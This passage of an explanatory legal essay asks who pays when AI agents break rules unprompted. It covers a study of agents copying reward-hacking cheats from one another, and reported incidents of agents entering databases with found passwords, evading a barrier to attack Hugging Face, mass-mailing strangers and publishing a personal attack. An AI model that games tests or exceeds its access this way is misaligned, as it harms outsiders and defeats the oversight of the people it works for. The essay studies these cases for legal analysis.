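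The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A business that now gives one of the worst models wide access to mail and files will have to justify that choice if a much better model would do the job at a similar price. The figures were published in December, so a business can't be blamed for ignoring them when it chose its model in October.

The ranking is weaker evidence about any particular harm. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for a sales firm to judge how closely they resemble its own work. Other tests can also give a different impression. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulated attacks, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra has Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate. Buying the newest model doesn't prove that a firm took care either. According to CyberScoop, AISI's tests in July found no link between cheating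 and how capable a model was, and its researchers suspected that training methods were the cause.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

An agent that rarely breaks rules when working alone may break them more often when it works with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could report the fault or submit correct code anyway, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

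When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Labelling the cheat "rejected" reduced cheating but did not stop it. After an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

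Causation is harder to prove when one agent may have copied another. Suppose the sales firm's agent shares a workspace with a marketing contractor's agent. The contractor's agent logs that it opened a client's database with a password it found, and the firm's agent then does the same to the partner's database. To hold the contractor liable, the partner has to show that the firm's agent would probably have stayed out of its database without that log entry.

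Going by Vaid's figures, the answer could depend heavily on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. If seeing a cheat never makes an agent more honest, about 90% of GPT-4.1's cheating after exposure (77 of the 86 percentage points) would not have happened without that exposure, compared with only 54% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, a test that 54% barely passes.

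The ordinary test can fail when there are several bad examples. Three accepted cheats raised Luna's rate to 100%, but one alone raised it almost as high. If three contractors each left one such example, each could correctly say that the agent would have cheated anyway because of the other two. American courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, someone who carelessly set one of them can't escape liability by pointing to the other. It isn't certain that a court would extend this rule to entries in a shared log.

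The study also identifies a choice that looks careless only in hindsight. With nothing from teammates to copy, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did. An employer might say the same thing to a new programmer without hesitation, and before November 2026 a deployer could hardly have known that the instruction was risky.

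Precautions worked in these experiments. In one, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84, though warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so nobody yet knows how readily agents would copy a break-in or a mass mailing.

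### Financial loss, hidden evidence and shared fault

A partner that proved carelessness and causation could still lose under the **economic-loss rule**, which generally bars recovery in negligence for purely financial loss without some injury to a person or damage to property. The general duty in the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law that Ayres and Balkin quote, likewise concerns conduct that creates a risk of "physical harm".

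In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak drove residents out of a neighbourhood near Los Angeles. California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when their customers left. English law is similar. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered for the metal ruined in its furnace but not for the batches it could not make during the power cut. Judges fear that otherwise one mistake could make a person liable to countless people for an unlimited amount.

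The agent copied the partner's data and damaged nothing, so the 40,000 dollars spent on the response is probably pure financial loss. The partner's best chance of recovering it is an exception for special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant recovered lost income from a builder who had carelessly delayed work on its premises, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The partner could argue for the exception because it works with the firm and may have trusted the firm with the password. The directory has a weaker argument because it has no relationship with the firm. Someone whose data an agent deletes has a stronger case than either, at least in courts that treat data as property.

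The 4,000 recipients cannot recover damages in negligence for annoyance alone. If European data protection law applies to the firm and the firm broke its rules, the people in the directory can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The firm avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

Evidence is another obstacle, because the provider holds much of it. The partner can demand the firm's instructions and the agent's log. But to show that the provider trained the model carelessly, the partner would need the provider's test results, its internal discussions and probably reruns of the model. An American court can order a provider to hand over documents, but only if the partner first sets out a plausible case. The provider will also want to protect its trade secrets. Experts who can interpret the material could easily cost more than the 40,000 dollars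 at stake.

Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he didn't have to prove how it happened. Barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and the defendant controlled the warehouse. It is harder to infer carelessness from an agent's violation, because several companies share control and models sometimes break rules despite real efforts to prevent it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

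**Shared fault** can reduce what the partner receives or make it harder to collect. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on the provider, 30% on the firm and 20% on the partner, which had protected its database with only a password. The partner bears 8,000 dollars of its 40,000-dollar loss and can recover the other 32,000. In some states it must collect 20,000 from the provider and 12,000 from the firm, and it loses the firm's share if the firm is bankrupt. In California it can collect all 32,000 dollars of financial loss from either the provider or the firm, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other.

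### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it, so the law covers providers, deployers and users. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), these defendants may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

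When the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined the bill, no defendant had yet succeeded with that defence. The committee cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a grieving passenger a discount that did not exist. The airline tried the defence by calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

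Two business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators responded by amending it on 2 September 2025, and the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes the amendments as clarifying the effect on other defences and evidence. The final law lets defendants present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

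AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone liable. The partner must still prove every part of its claim, and the economic-loss rule still applies. A defendant can also still argue that an element is missing, such as intent under a hacking statute, and a state law couldn't remove the intent requirement from the federal Act anyway.

In a California court, the sales firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to open the database. It could still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to do so. This argument rests on much the same facts, but the partner could rebut it with evidence of the published incidents, the password in the shared file and the one-sentence instruction that nobody wrote.

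## Whether the law treats an agent like an employee

If the sales firm's agent counted as its employee, the partner could claim without proving that the firm was careless. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. When a pizza delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the pizza company as well as the driver. The usual justification is that the company profits from the driving, decides who does it and can pay more easily than the driver.

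### Detours and frolics

An employer answers for an employee's wrongs only if they fall within the "scope of employment". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law on people who act for others, employees are within that scope while they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. They are outside it when they follow a course of their own without intending to serve any purpose of the employer.

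In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, apparently after leaving his route to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that the master had to pay if the servant had only made a detour while on business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury made the master pay. A delivery driver makes a detour by stopping for coffee between two orders, but goes on a frolic by taking the company's car to the beach for the weekend.

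Scope of employment is much wider than authority. Pizza companies don't authorise their drivers to run red lights, but they pay for the harm when a driver does. This makes the employee analogy attractive to anyone harmed by an act that nobody asked an AI agent to perform.

### Why the rule does not cover software

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, so somebody must have committed a wrong. Unlike a human driver, who owes a cyclist reasonable care, an AI agent has no legal duty to anyone, so a court can't find it negligent, and its user has no wrong by the agent to answer for. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares AI agents to animals. If a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner, because a dog can't be a defendant.

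The law also treats someone as another person's agent only if both agree to it, and Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent to anything. The Restatement's commentary explicitly excludes programs, calling them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" even when they malfunction in ways that neither designer nor user expected. In the year the Restatement appeared, Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine. Kolt objects that such descriptions no longer fit systems that can withhold information and deceive people. He is right about the technology, but these systems still have no legal duties.

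A user can still be liable if the law treats the agent as a tool, because people are responsible for what they do with tools and for leaving dangerous ones unattended. But the person harmed then usually has to prove that the user was careless or meant to do harm. Vicarious liability would not require that proof.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also regards agents as tools. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson sees anthropomorphic language as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

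Ferguson assumes in his example that the tool did as it was told. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents got around OpenAI's own barrier.

In 2024 Ferguson dissented from the Commission's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. This view and the comparison to tools put most of the responsibility on the person who gave the order, but in an unprompted violation nobody gave one. So companies that blame the agent can expect little sympathy from Ferguson, but his remarks don't settle which company should pay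 and, as Brinsa notes, they aren't law. The Commission may soon have to be more specific, because it has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

### What legal scholars would borrow

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior argued that the person or company behind an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, as an employer is for an employee, without proof of carelessness. The system wouldn't have to become a legal person. A court could ask whether the same conduct by an employee would have been a wrong and, if so, make the person or company behind the system pay.

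Mukherjee and Chang mention that Roman law held masters liable for business deals made by their slaves, even though slaves weren't legal persons. A master who had ordered the deal owed the full amount, but if the slave was only managing a fund the master had entrusted to him, the master owed no more than the fund was worth. Courts or legislatures could likewise attribute the acts of software to the people who use it, but that would be new law, without support in the Restatement.

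Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as unclear instructions, and to guide the design of new liability rules, rather than applying it to them directly. Under one rule he would adapt, people are liable for a representative's wrongs if they authorised the act or ratified it later. Under another, they are liable for harm they caused by carelessly choosing, training or supervising the representative. The second rule suits AI agents well because it covers the provider that trained the model as well as the firm that chose it.

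But Kolt also warns that part of agency law could let users reduce their liability by not controlling their agents, because people are generally less liable for those they control less. He would ask instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the invented case, the provider is probably better able to do both, but the firm could have prevented the break-in with one sentence.

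Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Human representatives who exceed their authority may lose their pay or have to honour a deal themselves, but neither penalty deters software. Desai and Riedl also fear that treating software like people could lead to legal personality for programs, which would shield the companies behind them from liability.

They give an example of how authority works between people. At three in the afternoon, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because a reasonable person in that position would think that the manager consented. But no reasonable assistant would think that the sales firm's request for 20 meetings included permission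 to open a partner's customer database.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal fiction called operational agency. A court would examine the AI system's conduct as if the system were a responsible actor, then trace the fault back to people. The system's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. A diagram of who influenced what would help the court divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

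Mukherjee and Chang give an example that closely resembles the copied directory. A user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. They argue that current law might hold nobody liable, partly because the request was too general to show intent.

In such a case, the safeguards that people built or failed to build are good evidence of what they intended, and much stronger evidence than the agent's pursuit of a goal.

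### Breaking the rules to finish the job

AI agents often break rules to complete a task. Human employees do this too, and courts have long dealt with it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had to pay because he was competing for passengers on its behalf, even if he did so recklessly and against its orders.

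The result differs when employees act for their own reasons. In *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor at a British supermarket chain put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Although his job had given him access to the data, the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for his actions, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

Most of the recorded violations by AI agents resemble the bus driver's. The model that avoided the fee in Georgia and the one that broke into a university's server were both completing assigned tasks, and the AI Village agents mailed strangers as acts of kindness. If human employees had done these things, their employers could hardly have called any of them a frolic. A clear prohibition would not have changed that, just as it did not for the bus company. Only an act unrelated to the request, such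 as copying a directory when the user wanted a letter formatted, looks like a frolic.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, but Hugging Face would have a better argument than OpenAI. The agents were trying to do well on exercises that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't serve its purposes, because it wanted to measure how well its models could hack and stolen answers ruin the measurement. But a salesperson who bribes a buyer to meet a quota also does something the employer never wanted, and courts would often treat that as part of the job.

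*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an even harder case. In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains a software project reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. The attack arose directly from the assigned work, even though it looks like a grudge. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a carpenter threw a hammer at another worker in a quarrel over a building job, and California's Supreme Court held the carpenter's employer liable because the quarrel arose from the work.

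### Employee or independent contractor?

Yao distinguishes three ways people work with AI. In "pure tool use", a person controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective. In "joint planning", the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent advises and the person acts. In "autonomous drift", the agent moves away from anything the user endorsed. Yao compares drift to a frolic, so the user would not be liable and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

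How many violations count as frolics depends on how broadly one defines drift. In one passage Yao includes any action that "no human specifically authorized". That would make nearly every violation in this area a frolic, whereas courts have held employers liable even for acts they had expressly forbidden. Yao's rule for sorting cases is narrower. A court would search the log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. If it found one, the case would count as joint planning, even if the user never authorised the act. The case would count as drift only if the agent had replaced the user's goal with another. Few recorded violations would be frolics under this rule.

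Yao then compares the agent to an independent contractor, so the user would still usually escape liability. Someone who hires a roofing company says what needs fixing and leaves the method to the roofers, so the customer generally isn't liable if they drop a tile on a passer-by. Yao's main example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship that would cost him 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. Yao would first blame the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without asking, and would blame Heyneman only if he had approved the payment or knowingly given the agent a free hand.

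This seems fair to Heyneman, who was the main victim of his own agent. It is less convincing when the agent harms an outsider, because the comparison with a contractor fails in two ways. Courts mainly ask whether the customer had the right to control how the work was done, not whether the customer used that right. Few customers have the right to tell a roofer how to hold a hammer, but a user can usually give an agent instructions about any step and stop it at any time. A roofing company is also a separate business, which can buy insurance and which an injured passer-by can sue. If the user of an AI agent doesn't pay for the harm, there is no contractor to sue. Yao treats the developer as the contractor, though the developer may never have known about the job.

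The comparison also gives firms an incentive to instruct their agents less closely, which worries Kolt. The sales firm gave its agent a goal and one limit, which makes the agent look very much like a contractor. A more careful firm that spelled out how to find customers would look more like an employer, and could have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful than the comparison. It requires developers to build four things:

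- a request for confirmation before any high-risk act, including acts that affect outsiders
- information on how certain a recommendation is and what it rests on
- regular checks during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- records that nobody can alter unnoticed

A judge can check whether a product has these features without understanding how the model works. If a company controlled the records and some are missing, the court could hold that against the company. The standard would have required the sales agent to ask before mailing strangers or opening the partner's database. It is less specific about how the agent should ask. A person who has to approve 4,000 emails one at a time will soon stop reading them, and Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking "yes". Asking once about the whole mailing would probably work better.

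### Who would the employer be?

If an AI agent did count as an employee, a court would have to decide who its employer was, because several parties share the things an employer normally does.

| What an employer does | Who does it for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Chooses the worker | The deployer, or a user who picks the model |
| Trains the worker | The provider |
| Assigns the task | The user |
| Supervises the work | The user and deployer, and the provider through its monitors |
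| Dismisses the worker | Any of them can stop using the agent, but only the provider can withdraw the model from all its customers |
| Profits from the work | All of them |

Courts have faced a similar problem with workers on loan. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a company loading a ship, and the driver injured someone. Although the hire contract classed him as the loading company's servant, the House of Lords held the harbour authority responsible, because the loading company could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane.

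The user of an AI agent resembles the loading company, and the provider, whose training shapes how the agent works, resembles the harbour authority. The case also counts against providers that rely on their terms of service, since the clause in the hire contract didn't decide who had to pay the injured man. Providers can answer that the harbour authority knew where its driver was working, while they have millions of users and rarely know what any one agent is doing. A deployer that writes the agent's standing instructions and chooses its tools also controls much of how the agent works.

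A court might hold both the user and the provider liable instead of choosing one as the agent's employer. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker on loan flooded a factory, and the English Court of Appeal held the two companies entitled to control his work liable in equal shares. This approach would suit many agent cases, since the user could have limited the task and the provider trained the model. Bills that make developers directly liable would avoid the question of who counts as the employer.

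### Apparent authority and ratification

Two other rules from agency law can bind a business to acts it never authorised. Under **apparent authority**, a business is bound if its own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that someone could act for it. If a shop puts a person behind the counter, customers can rely on the prices that person quotes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects outsiders to make the same argument about AI agents that a company places on its website.

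The Davos organisers could have tried it against Heyneman by arguing that he let the agent negotiate for him. He could have replied that nothing he did suggested the agent could spend 24,000 francs. The dispute never reached that point. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), about the chatbot that invented a discount, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its AI tells customers. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", which would have been a poor defence even if a human employee had made the mistake. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

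*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so it did not need to rely on vicarious liability. And the passenger was a customer who relied on information from the airline's own website, while someone whose server an agent enters has not relied on anything.

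In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software that screens job applicants, for discrimination after many employers turned him down. In 2024 a federal trial court in California let his claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit takes the ruling as a sign that AI vendors can be directly liable, not only the businesses that use their products.

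That may be true in discrimination law, where the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, but the main hacking statute has no such wording. The ruling also came at an early stage, when the court had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts. Most importantly, the agent in that case was Workday, a company that can agree to act for others and pay damages, so the court didn't have to decide whether software can be anyone's agent.

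**Ratification** applies when someone knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act. The law then treats the act as if that person had authorised it from the start. If an assistant orders a 900-dollar office chair without permission and the manager decides to keep it, the manager can't later refuse to pay.

### The sales firm with a human assistant

Suppose the sales firm had given the same request and shared file to a junior assistant, who took the same three steps. All three would probably fall within the scope of employment, because each was an attempt to book the meetings.

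This would change little for the emails, since the firm probably counts as their sender anyway, but it would help the directory somewhat more. If the assistant had opened an account in the firm's name from a company email address, the directory could argue that the assistant's apparent authority bound the firm, and claim its 7,000 dollars for breach of contract. It can make a similar argument about an AI agent, but it would have to show that giving software a company address suggests the software has permission to sign contracts.

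The partner would gain the most. A human assistant who opened the database knowing that it belonged to the partner and that the firm had no permission to use it would have intended unauthorised access. The partner could sue the assistant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and ask the court to hold the firm liable for its employee's actions. Some trial courts have let claims of this kind go ahead. The same claim fails with an AI agent because no person intended the access. The firm could therefore save 40,000 dollars by using software instead of a person, the kind of result Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

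A court could avoid that result by attributing the agent's apparent intent to the firm, as it would an employee's. But American companies can also be convicted of crimes that their employees commit at work, so the same step might make the firm criminally liable. Judges who read the Act narrowly in Amazon's case against Perplexity are unlikely to take that step. Congress could attribute the agent's apparent intent to the firm only in claims for compensation.

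Ratification might help the partner if the sales manager reads the log on Tuesday and has staff call the new leads anyway, because the firm would then have knowingly accepted the benefit of Monday's break-in. The firm could object that only the act of a legal representative can be ratified, and that software isn't one. The partner may have a simpler claim under trade secret law. A customer list can be a trade secret, and a business that uses one while knowing how it was obtained can be liable for the use itself. The manager should instead delete the leads and call the partner.

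## Liability without fault, and who could pay

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that an AI agent may do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, whoever the agent harms bears the cost. Some existing rules could make a company pay without proof that anyone was careless, and legislators have proposed several more.

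### When nobody is liable

Weil's claim holds when four things are true at once:

1. No person intended the act or knew that it would happen.
2. The user, the deployer and the provider all took reasonable care, or the person harmed can't prove otherwise.
3. Nobody can show a defect in the product.
4. The law doesn't attribute the agent's conduct to any person.

The invented sales firm was arguably careless, because it left out a one-sentence instruction that might have protected its partner. A more careful firm might tell its agent to stay out of other companies' systems, remove the passwords from its shared files and pick a model that the provider had tested thoroughly. The agent could still find the partner's password in a forgotten forwarded email and use it to open the database. A human assistant who did that could go to prison, but the partner would have nobody to sue over the agent's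 actions, because neither the firm nor the provider was careless.

Prosecutors couldn't charge the firm either. An American company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit at work for its benefit, and an English company is liable for crimes that its senior managers commit. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that both rules require a human with a guilty mind.

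Few recorded incidents are as free of carelessness as this example. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic's test environment had internet access by mistake. But a victim who can't prove carelessness is no better off than one whose case involves none. The sponsors of a 2025 Rhode Island bill gave this as their reason for acting. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, victims are unlikely to have a claim against a careful user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. This gap in liability should also widen as companies become more careful, because a larger share of the remaining harm will be nobody's fault.

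Even if someone was careless, negligence law usually doesn't compensate a purely financial loss like the partner's 40,000 dollars. A rule that removes the need to prove fault may keep that limit, and then the partner would still get nothing.

### Is an unasked act a defect?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. The victim doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer, or even to be a customer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), part of a new car's drive shaft apparently fell off, and the car hit another car. California's Supreme Court held that the people in the other car could rely on the rule just as the buyer could. An outsider harmed by an AI agent is in much the same position as the people in that other car.

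American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. This category fits agents badly, because every customer of a model gets the same weights. If an agent breaks into a system once in 500 runs, every copy of it has the same tendency.

A design defect affects the whole product line. In most states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This requires weighing costs against risks, much as in a negligence case, so liability for design is less strict than the name "strict liability" suggests. Unlike in a negligence case, the court examines the product and doesn't have to find that any engineer was careless.

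Claimants normally hire experts to describe a safer design that nobody has built. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic itself had built a safer design, a version trained to give up on blocked tasks. Anthropic could answer that its staff found this version much less usable, but the claimant would still start from an unusually strong position. Gray Swan's figures on cheating might also help, since a rival model that does the same work and breaks fewer rules is evidence that a safer design is possible.

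An act that nobody asked for can be good evidence of a defect, though it doesn't prove one by itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault without studying the car's software. An agent that logs in to a stranger's database looks similar. A defect is harder to infer if the agent sends 4,000 emails because its user set no limit, since a badly instructed person might have done roughly the same.

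The third kind of defect is a failure to warn. Providers do warn their customers that agents may act in unintended ways, but the partner firm never received such a warning and couldn't have acted on it. A warning to the user protects outsiders only if the user can do something about the risk. A user who reads only that a model "may take unexpected actions" can't tell from that what precautions to take, such as which file to move.

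Product liability applies to an agent only if a court decides that the agent is a product. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and many have treated software as a service or as information. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. The court let a product claim go ahead because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas the app expressed. This reasoning fits a claim about an agent even better, because logging in to a server doesn't express an idea. However, the ruling came at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other courts. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product cases, describes a global trend towards treating software as a product.

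Even if the partner won on all these points, product liability law would do little for it, because American courts usually exclude purely financial losses under that law too.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Agents already on sale by then remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update may count as a new product.

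A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after release. According to the directive's introductory text, manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm it causes, which is about as close as any law in force comes to describing an unprompted violation.

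The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. A provider could hardly use this defence now for agents' general tendency to enter systems without permission, because that tendency is already known.

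The limits on who can claim, and for what, are much less generous.

| Loss | Can the victim claim it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data, such as family photographs | Yes |
| Data used for professional purposes | No |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Breach of privacy, by itself | No |
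| Any loss suffered by a company | No |

A freelance photographer whose agent wipes a home computer could therefore claim for lost holiday pictures but not for wedding pictures taken for a paying client. PocketOS couldn't have claimed under the directive, because it is a company and the data it lost was business data.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Some may miss the deadline, as often happens, and a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. So a victim in a late country would mostly depend on the old national rules, though judges must read those in line with the directive as far as they can. The UK left the EU before the revision and still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which it is doubtful whether software alone is a product.

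### Dynamite, electricity and frightened mink

American courts impose liability for some activities without asking about fault or defects. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays for damage to nearby houses, however carefully they set the charges. The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine.

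Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous if it isn't in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Weil argued in a 2024 article that training and deploying the most advanced models should qualify. His reasoning is roughly that nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, so a serious risk remains after all reasonable precautions. Only a few companies build them, and they can weigh the risk against the profit before going ahead.

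The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill along similar lines. It relies on the degree of risk, the fact that reasonable care does not remove it, and the "concentration of the activity in a small number of commercially benefiting actors".

One objection is that ordinary agent use is neither rare nor especially dangerous. People use agents for spreadsheets and restaurant bookings, and the great majority of runs harm nobody. Weil can answer that the dangerous activity is building the model, which few companies do. But the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as a common activity, even when one company supplies a whole town, because wires run to nearly every building. A model with millions of users seems closer to that case than to the use of dynamite.

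Even if a court accepted Weil's description, the rule would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. The farmer lost his claim because the risks that make blasting dangerous are flying rock and shaking ground, not frightened animals. If frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a provider could argue that the rule doesn't cover harm from an opened customer database.

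The Future of Life Institute has accepted this limit. According to its summary, only frontier developers would be strictly liable, and only for catastrophic harm. That is a defensible way to deal with the worst risks, but it would not change liability for any of the incidents described so far. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

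### Bills that would make somebody pay

Legislators can override the limits that courts have imposed. Congress and two states have considered proposals that differ in who would pay, which losses they would cover, and which defenses they would allow.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. This is the federal proposal aimed most directly at the gap Weil identifies, but Trahan published it as a discussion draft, a step before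 introducing a bill.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025, according to congress.wiki. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would treat AI systems as products in federal law and make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. A developer would also be liable for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

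Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer can't argue that a habit nobody planned falls outside the design. Its definition of "harm" includes financial injury, which would remove the partner's main obstacle. The claimant must still show a defect or carelessness, though a court may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one.

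A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Hawley's separate bill with Chris Murphy is narrower and covers hacking by agents.

New York and Rhode Island have considered bills with a test that closely matches Weil's description. A court would ask whether the agent's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if an adult human had done it. If so, and if nobody who used or adapted the model was to blame, the developer would pay, however careful it had been.

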